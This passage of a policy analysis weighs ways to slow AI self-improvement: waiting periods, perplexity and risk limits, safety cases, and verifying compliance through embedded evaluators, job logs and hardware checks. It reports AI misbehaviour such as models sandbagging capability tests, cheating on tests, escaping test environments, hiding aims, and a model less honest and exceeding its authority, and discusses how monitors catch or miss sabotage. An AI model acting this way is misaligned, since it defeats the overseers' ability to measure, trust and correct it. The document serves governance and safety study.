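| Time halves, no wait | Month 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Time halves, 3-month wait | Month 6 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Time falls 10%, no wait | Month 6 | 11.4 | 16.3 | 20.6 |
| Time falls 10%, 3-month wait | Month 6 | 11.7 | 16.9 | 21.5 |

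The wait makes the fourth successor take a third longer in the strong loop but only about 4% longer in the weak one. The reason is that research continues during the wait at the older model's pace. If a new model needs a fraction r of the time that the older one needs for the same work, a wait of w months costs

delay per generation = w × (1 − r)

as long as the older model does not finish the next generation before the wait ends. For a three-month wait, that is 1.5 months when r is 0.5 and 0.3 months when r is 0.9. If new models did not speed up research at all, the wait would cost nothing. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid therefore have little reason to oppose the rule, as the AI Futures Project points out.

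In the strong loop without a waiting period, the development times (6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to 12 months, so the company would in theory run through infinitely many generations within a year. In practice, training each model takes time, which slows the loop, but *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, an analysis published by Forethought, argues that better algorithms could keep shortening training. The condition Ord identified for growth approaching infinity is that the time for one turn of the loop shrinks towards zero. A legal wait rules this out by setting a minimum time between a model's completion and its first contribution to research.

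But progress still speeds up under a fixed wait. If the example continues, the seventh successor arrives in month 18 and the 23rd in month 21, because models that have finished their wait are by then extremely fast. Other limits would slow a real company long before that. If the regulator instead froze research at the level of the first successor, a new model would arrive every three months, and only the sixth would arrive in month 21. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that an enforced speed limit on AI progress would in effect ban "strong recursion", the runaway form of self-improvement. That is true of a limit on progress itself, but a waiting period has the same effect only if the regulator lengthens it as models get faster. The regulator's power to extend the wait is therefore essential to Amodei's proposal.

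### How much time it would gain

Lifland gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model for two milestones. The earlier is an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later is one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
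| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The wait delays the first milestone by about its own length and the second by nearly twice that. This fits the worked example, in which the losses add up over several generations.

All of these figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for a 60- to 90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. The start date is unrealistic because Amodei published his proposal only a month before it, and the proposal covers only significantly more capable models, not every improvement. The estimate for a 14-day wait assumes that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

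A wait of 60 to 90 days gains less time than a 15% cap on capability research, which Larsen and Dean estimate would gain a year. But the wait also restricts a company less, because the company can keep all its research compute. A nine-month wait would be much stricter. In the example with halving times, it would delay the fourth successor from month 11.25 to month 19.5.

### Small updates and new models

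If a rule covers only significantly more capable models, companies can avoid it by improving their models in small steps. Suppose it applies to any model that scores at least 3 points higher than the previous one on a capability index. A company that gains 1 point a month would never have to wait, even though its models would improve by 12 points in a year.

Applying the waiting period to every update would also delay fixes. If engineers discovered that their research agents cheated on tests and trained them to stop, the corrected version would have to wait 90 days while the cheating version kept doing research.

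One of elifland and romeo's definitions would solve both problems. A company with a three-month lag could use any model that is no more capable than the best one it had trained three months earlier. Small gains would count, because the comparison is always with an older model, and a repair that adds no capability could go into use immediately. The definition relies on accurate capability tests, though, and a company would gain from making a new model look weaker than it is.

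A waiting rule also has to deal with companies that produce new models quickly. Freedom Bunker reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google had finished training each one shortly before its release, a 60-day wait would have barred all four from its AI research on 18 November.

Companies that train models more often would still have an advantage under such a rule. With a three-month wait, a company that finishes a model every six months would do its research with models between three and nine months old. If it finished one every month, its research models would never be more than about four months old. Companies would therefore have a reason to train in smaller, more frequent steps, which would also give evaluators more models to examine.

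### When the clock starts

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both start the wait at the end of training. That point is not always obvious, because developers often follow pretraining with long stages of reinforcement learning and save intermediate versions. If the wait started after pretraining, most of it could be over before the model was finished. If it started only when all training ended, and the rule did not mention intermediate versions, the company could use one of them for research in the meantime. A rule should treat every saved version as the new model and restart the wait whenever further training makes the model more capable.

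Companies also test a model after training it, and they might not use it widely until they have the results. If testing takes two weeks anyway, a 14-day wait adds no delay. A regulator could avoid this by starting the wait when outside evaluators get full access, which would give the evaluators the entire period to study the model and give companies a reason to provide access early.

If the waiting period started at public release, the public would always get each model before the company could use it for AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks its version would probably have the same result even when the wait starts at the end of training, and that this would help society respond. But starting the wait at release would give companies a reason to release models too soon, and a company that withheld a dangerous model could not use it in its own research at all. Anthropic has paused general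 releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and this rule would discourage such pauses.

### What the new model may do while it waits

Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. An exemption would let a new model start on such work immediately. It would also let researchers use the model to study its own faults, which is one purpose of the wait.

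The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It also suggests allowing safety research only on the compute set aside for published safety work.

Testing needs an exemption from the waiting period, because evaluators can only measure how good a model is at AI research by having it do some. But if the model discovers a faster training method during a test, the company benefits before the wait is over. The rule could require evaluators to keep such results from the company's researchers until then.

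The ban should also cover indirect use. A company could have its new model write training data for the next one without calling it a research agent. It could also use the new model to retrain an older one that has already finished its wait. Requiring the retrained model to wait again would prevent this second workaround. In other cases, auditors would have to look at what the model did and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some trial and error.

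Finally, the rule has to specify whose use it restricts. Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic, so if the company sold a new model during the 14 days, a rival could use it for research straight away. The lag that elifland and romeo call uniform applies both inside and outside the company. A complete ban on outside use would close this loophole but also keep the model from ordinary customers. Amodei's legal wording is less drastic, because it forbids a particular use of the model without limiting the ban to its developer. Companies that sell access would then have to watch for customers who use the model to develop frontier AI.

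### Too short, too weak or too much power for the regulator

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, the waits gain only 84 days, and even that assumes no progress during the waits. In the example with halving times, the older model would do half as much work during each wait as the new one would, so the six waits would gain at most 42 days.

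Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Lifland calls the effect of 14 days non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique. The practice may well be more valuable than the delay, since Anthropic can learn which uses are hard to classify before any law depends on classifying them.

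Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. But the longer wait would hurt Anthropic commercially, since a delay of about two months could use up much of its lead over other American companies. This supports a law that covers all of them more than it supports the claim that 14 days is enough.

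The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that other parts of Amodei's plan are enforceable. He expects companies could game the risk reports it requires, and he says they aren't giving outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law requiring a waiting period would have the same weakness, because to enforce it, outsiders would need to know when a model finished training and what it has done since.

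Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees the regulator as the danger. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The concern about newcomers is a weak argument against a waiting period, because a start-up that doesn't train frontier models would not have to wait. The concern about officials applies mainly to their power to extend the wait. A legislature could limit that power by fixing the normal period in law, setting a maximum for each extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons.

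Some critics also expect China to continue at full speed. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up much of it if Chinese developers did not slow down. ChinaTalk argues that they probably would slow down somewhat, because they learn from American models, and concludes that restricting the use of AI in AI research would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

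The AI Futures Project's more basic criticism of any fixed lag, including its own, is that a model that behaves well waits as long as one that developers have caught trying to pass its aims to its successor. Developers should stop using the second model until they have fixed the problem, but a fixed rule would let it start research after 90 days. Amodei's agency could keep extending the wait if it had some way to judge which models are too dangerous to use.

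## Setting limits by measured capability or assessed risk

To hold back the most dangerous models, a regulator first needs a way to identify them. One way is to test how well models do AI research. The regulator could also track a general measure of capability, or ask outside assessors to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The result could trigger a longer waiting period, a tighter limit on research compute or a halt to training.

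### Thresholds for AI research

Three leading American companies have set thresholds of this kind for themselves. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of its pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause, and the company treated this as met in its filing of 10 November. In February, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause, so meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige it to stop training.

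OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made self-improvement one of three capabilities the company tracks, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Under that version, a model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it outperforms human research scientists, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

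In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Self-improvement of that kind would be close to the Critical level. OpenAI's "automated research intern", announced the same month, seems closer to the assistant that defines the High level.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for AI's ability to speed up AI development. AI reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company also committed to reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before deploying such a model at scale, even internally.

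Thresholds based on pace give a late warning. If a company works at five times its normal pace and needs three months to confirm it, it makes 15 months' worth of normal progress in the meantime. Testing a model's skills can give an earlier warning, but a company could train its model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on AI research tasks and seeing whether a hidden ability appears. Automated auditors could also search the company's work for training that taught the model to underperform.

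These thresholds mostly determine which safeguards a company needs. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress would instead use them to redirect research. They want the government to specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. It would then give companies that cross this threshold incentives to shift resources from their riskiest research, partly to work that makes further automation safer.

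The main reason to prepare a threshold now but not slow research yet is that the danger is uncertain. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but acknowledge that compute shortages and diminishing returns might keep progress at its current rate. They want any measure to be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, and to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. They also want it to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

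A threshold suits these aims because it puts little burden on companies until they cross it, but someone has to notice the crossing in time. Fist and Khan cannot rule out jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos every week or even every day. At only eight times the normal pace, a company tested every three months could make two years' worth of progress between tests. The regulator should therefore require a new test after a set amount of progress, and start moving resources at a warning level below the threshold.

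### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on a measure that does not depend on particular tasks. His argument, set out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is that later stages of training mostly draw out abilities that a model acquired when it was pretrained to predict text. A measure of prediction could therefore remain useful after models reach the top scores on today's benchmarks.

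A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it gives every possible token a probability. Its log-perplexity on a text of N tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Perplexity itself is the exponential of this number. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a very short text, its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

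OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What models at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model began solving open problems in mathematics |
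| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November and asked other developers to join, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments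 would play.

For a slowdown, a limit set by perplexity has an advantage over a cap on the size of training runs, because it stays effective as methods improve. A company that finds a better method reaches the limit with less compute but still has to stop there. It can also measure perplexity during pretraining, so it does not have to finish training a dangerous model to learn that it has passed the limit.

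The perplexity limit would cover the self-improvement that worries Pachocki most. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve mathematical problems. He attributes the steep fall in perplexity during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But the limit would not stop a company from accumulating better methods while it waits, so preventing an overhang would also require a limit on research.

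### Gains that leave perplexity unchanged

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they came almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a perplexity slightly below GPT-4's, most of that progress could still have happened.

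A company that has reached a limit on pretraining could still have its agents build better tools and training environments for years. Pachocki could reply that later training only draws out what pretraining put in, so a limit on pretraining eventually limits everything else. That may be true, but nobody knows how much ability is left to draw out of today's pretrained models. A slowdown therefore needs a second limit, measured on the finished model with its reasoning and tools switched on, and crossing either limit should trigger the rule. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and long AI research tasks would be the most useful of these for tracking self-improvement.

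Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. That difference is nearly as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open mathematical problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

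If the limit were measured only on code, a company could leave some code out of pretraining to stay above the limit, then add it in a later stage. Testing on several kinds of secret text after each stage of training would make this harder.

Equal steps in perplexity also don't mean equal steps in ability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor that no model can go below, and nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's code would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only about a sixth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring large leaps in ability. Successive limits should therefore probably get closer together.

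Mowshowitz also doubts that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time. Pachocki himself says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. So a limit of 0.70 would stop developers from going beyond models they have had time to study, but it would not mark a point known to be dangerous.

The milestone for lifting a limit has to be as precise as the limit itself. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, but a company could claim that almost any new monitor qualifies. Developers could instead agree on a test in which models attempt planted acts of sabotage. A monitor would have to catch about 300 attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of them. Even then, a model trying to avoid notice might behave differently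 from one acting out a planted attempt.

### A monthly limit on risk

Regulators care about capability mainly because of the harm it could cause, and the same model can be much safer in one company than in another. The AI Futures Project therefore considers a limit on risk the ideal rule, though it would need more preparation than the project's other proposals. Several outside assessors, given the same access as employees, would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average. A company over the limit would have to slow down or improve its safeguards.

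To illustrate, the group imagines three frontier companies and a period of 18 months, which is how long AI might take at full speed to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. In the example, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group translates that 40% into an average of about 1% per company per month. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so the total risk is

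1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

or 42%. The formula assumes that the risk in each company-month is independent of the others.

The AI Futures Project itself calls this threshold "enormously high". The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over a month, a 1% risk is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times as high, and the failure would permanently disempower humanity and possibly drive it extinct. Yet the group thinks 1% might be extremely hard to achieve. For example, companies would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and assessors would need to be confident that the companies would follow those plans.

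Another weakness of a monthly limit is that the total risk it allows grows as the transition gets longer. If a slowdown stretched the 18 months to three years, three companies each at 1% a month would together run a risk of 66%, not much below the 75% of going at full speed. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.5%. The regulator should therefore set a risk budget for the whole transition and divide it over the expected time, leaving more for the later months if those are more dangerous.

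The result depends heavily on who the assessors are. If three assessors, weighted equally, estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is 1.9% and the company is over the limit. Without the third, the average is 0.35% and the company can continue. Assessors also have little practice at such estimates, and METR's existing risk report on frontier companies gives no numerical risk.

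Still, a risk limit rewards choices that other limits don't. A company might accept an algorithm ten times less efficient because people can follow its reasoning. It would also have to withdraw a model caught trying to pass on its aims, which neither a waiting period nor a compute cap requires. But the AI Futures Project warns that monthly assessments may give companies too little reason to invest in long-term safety research. A government could also use them to punish a company it disliked, since bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove.

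### Can safety cases carry a slowdown now?

A company would use a safety case to show that it meets such a limit. For a research agent, the company might argue that the agent cannot escape its test environment, that monitors would catch an attempt at sabotage, and that its training gave it no reason to try. The company needs evidence for each claim, and an assessor looks for gaps.

Assessors who start out unsure whether a model is safe need very strong evidence. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding dangerous aims. To reduce this to 1%, they need evidence that is about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a deceptive one. Good behaviour in tests may fall far short of that, since a deceptive model could also behave well. The company can instead try to show that its controls would hold even if the model were deceptive.

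OpenAI has begun to work this way. Its guidelines of 29 September cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which its agents have caused trouble. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, set a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and keep records that agents cannot alter. A live monitor should pause a training run when it detects dangerous behaviour. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

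By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its own safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In September, a review led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and more inclined to exceed its authority. Research could still continue, and the company hoped to use the same base model for further training, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

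Amodei wants the law to go further and require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. He also wants the government to be able to block either step, or a release. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because risk assessment is so immature. Zvi has doubts about the required risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

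Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a slowdown should not currently be based on safety cases. Under the rule he criticises, a company must convince auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if they are not convinced. One of his objections is that this rule covers only the danger from deployment. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it has built a dangerous model, and a company that waits until the danger is close may not stop in time. Rivals would also find a promise to stop later less convincing than a slowdown today. The rule could also discourage companies from running the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

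Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve. He expects dangerous work to continue with official approval. He is less worried that auditors might favour some companies, or stop development for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

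Amodei's version partly answers the first objection, because it covers training and internal use as well as releases, but it does not answer the second. Since the company has to make the case, a lack of good evidence should in principle count against it, which would make the rule too strict, if anything. Westover predicts that the rule would be too lenient, but that depends on auditors giving way under pressure. This is plausible when a refusal could cost a company billions of dollars and the auditor cannot point to a clear standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could write clearer standards but would belong to the industry it was meant to restrain.

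Neither Westover nor the rest of his group rejects risk assessment, but he wants governments to slow AI research now by simpler means while researchers develop the science. His suggestions include a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, and a cap on research compute at either zero or 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026.

A regulator can combine simple limits with safety cases by letting a poor safety case tighten the limits but not letting a good one loosen them. The basic slowdown would then stay in place even if a safety case were approved by mistake. Developers would have less incentive to use safer methods, however, so the regulator might let assessors relax the limits once they have a record of accurate forecasts. Assessors cannot build that record by forecasting takeovers, but they could forecast more frequent events, such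 as how often agents will escape their test environments in the next three months. If an assessor expected two escapes and there were 20, the regulator would have good reason not to accept that assessor's estimate of a 1% risk of takeover.

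## Checking that companies comply

Assessors can judge a company's risk only from what the company lets them see. Inspectors who enforce a simpler limit have the same problem, and what they need to see depends on the limit.

| Limit | What an inspector must find out | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | How many operations went into each model, over all stages of training | Job logs, saved versions of models |
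| Cap on research compute | How many chips the company has and what they are doing | Chip inventory, job logs, customer records |
| Waiting period | When each model finished training and which model did which work | Register of saved versions, records of AI agents |
| Limit on capability or risk | What the company's best models can do, released or not | The inspector's own tests |
| Restriction on research subjects | What staff and AI agents have learned | Research records, training code, interviews |

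An inspector can learn little about any of this from products on sale, and even data on unreleased models may not be enough. The Indian Express notes that METR knew Anthropic's latest unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that the company used other code names internally. Those labels were enough for a study of pace, but to check a waiting period, an inspector would need the real names or, better, a digital fingerprint of each saved version. Otherwise nobody could match a model in the agents' records with the date it finished training.

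### Why chips are easier to count than ideas

A few manufacturers make most advanced AI chips, which are expensive and need a lot of electricity. A million H100-class chips draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. By contrast, an idea for a better training method needs no building to house it, and a researcher can copy it in seconds or remember it.

Small-scale research on algorithms is the hardest activity to detect, because its experiments use so little compute that they are nearly as hard to see as ideas. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent tested a method by training a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A thousand such tests take 500 chip-hours. A company with a million chips has 24 million chip-hours a day, so they would use 0.002% of one day's compute, far less than the error in any audit of the total.

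An inspector is more likely to notice a new method once the company uses it in a large run. The inspector can compare the training code with a list of approved methods, as in the MIRI draft, or measure how much compute the company now needs to reach a fixed score. If that amount fell by two-thirds in three months while the company declared almost no research, the inspector would have good reason to ask why, though the explanation might be innocent, such as a method from a published paper. Both checks can detect a new method only after it has been discovered.

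### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Companies first used looser arrangements. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, but kept the right to approve which non-public information METR disclosed. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

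Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

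OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Conversations with pre-approved staff; redaction of confidential information |
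| METR at OpenAI, two assessments | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Access that OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

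OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce, one of its evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

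Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI designed its programme to check compliance with a slowdown. The evaluators mostly study whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. An inspector checking research compute would need chip inventories, job logs and customer records, but Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so it doesn't show how the company uses its other chips.

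METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration came closer to an inspection, because METR saw data on training compute and headcount. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish describes the study as separate from the embedded programme. The study shows how hard it is to report on such data. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and found some of the redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of this difficulty. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

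A government could use embedded evaluators immediately, though nobody has tried them for this purpose. A team of six will miss much of what happens at a large company, especially if the company chooses whom they meet. The risk to trade secrets is high, because evaluators see nearly everything and become a target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices, which keeps secrets in the building but may also let OpenAI see what the evaluators examine.

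### Staff who report violations

If the penalties are harsh enough, the AI Futures Project thinks that whistleblower interviews and protections might be sufficient to verify how a company divides its compute. Much depends on how many people know about a violation. If 50 people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. With three people, it is 14%. The formula assumes that people decide independently, whereas in practice colleagues may discourage or encourage one another. Still, moving a fifth of a company's chips from customers to research would probably involve dozens of staff, while a few small experiments might involve two or three. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to miss the same small-scale research that a count of chips misses.

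Embedded evaluators can't easily double as a channel for such reports. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules reduce leaks and rumours, but they would expose anyone who wanted to report a violation. A regulator needs its own confidential channel and the right to interview staff in private, which METR has asked developers to allow.

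Legal protection for whistleblowers is incomplete, and Fist and colleagues still list it among the measures Congress should legislate. Whistleblowing exposes few trade secrets if the law protects reports to the regulator but not public disclosures.

### Job logs and AI reviewers

Large computing clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns each job to particular chips and records who started it, when it ran and how many chips it used. An auditor first checks that the chips in the log match the chips in the building. The auditor then draws jobs at random, in proportion to the compute they used, and compares each job's label with its code and output.

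Companies already keep such logs to run their clusters, so this method is the closest to being ready. It would miss chips that are not connected to the scheduler, and small jobs with false labels. Logs also reveal a company's priorities, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among commercially sensitive information. To limit the exposure, the company could keep the logs and send the inspector only a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's file. The inspector could later request any day's file and check it against the fingerprint for changes.

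To check compliance with a waiting period, the auditor also has to review the records of what AI agents did, which contain far more text than people can read. An AI reviewer can sort the records into AI research and other work, while people check a random sample of its decisions. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early trial of this approach. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

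Even a fairly accurate reviewer would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 out of a million records describe AI research by a model that should not yet be used for it. A reviewer that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are right. The reviewer is still useful, because people would have 28,800 records to examine instead of a million, and a violation on this scale would appear many times among them.

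METR relied on Anthropic's own models as reviewers at Anthropic. A regulator would do better to use another developer's model, because a company's models might overlook violations by the company or by the models themselves. To keep one company's secrets from the other, the regulator would have to run the model on hardware that neither company controls.

### Checks built into the hardware

Some newer AI chips can prove what software is loaded on them, a feature called attestation. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. The chip computes a fingerprint of its software and signs it with the key. An inspector anywhere can then verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. Someone has to examine each program once before approving it, but the inspector doesn't need to see the company's code at every check.

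Existing attestation mainly verifies a chip's identity and basic software. Proving to an inspector who distrusts the owner what a whole cluster is working on is much harder. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, governments would still have to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for this, and inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the chips. In 2026, Fist and colleagues were still recommending that the United States speed up work on verification technology. Inspectors also can't use attestation to check chips that lack it or that nobody has declared.

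Network monitoring relies on the fact that training moves far more data than serving customers does. When thousands of chips train one model, they repeatedly exchange updates to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange moves about two terabytes for every copy of the model. Customers mostly send and receive text, which involves far less data. A meter between groups of chips can record the amount and pattern of traffic without reading its contents, so it intrudes little on privacy.

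Operators already measure this traffic, but an inspector would need independent meters and an agreed test for telling the patterns apart. The method would miss experiments small enough to fit on one server. It also can't distinguish a customer's agent from a research agent, since both run a trained model.

Converting chips to inference only would prevent training instead of monitoring for it. A regulator could require locked software that runs only approved models, or slow the connections between groups of chips so much that large training runs become impractical. Slower connections are feasible with today's equipment, but an inspector would have to make sure they stay slow. Locked software depends on the same tamper-resistant hardware as attestation.

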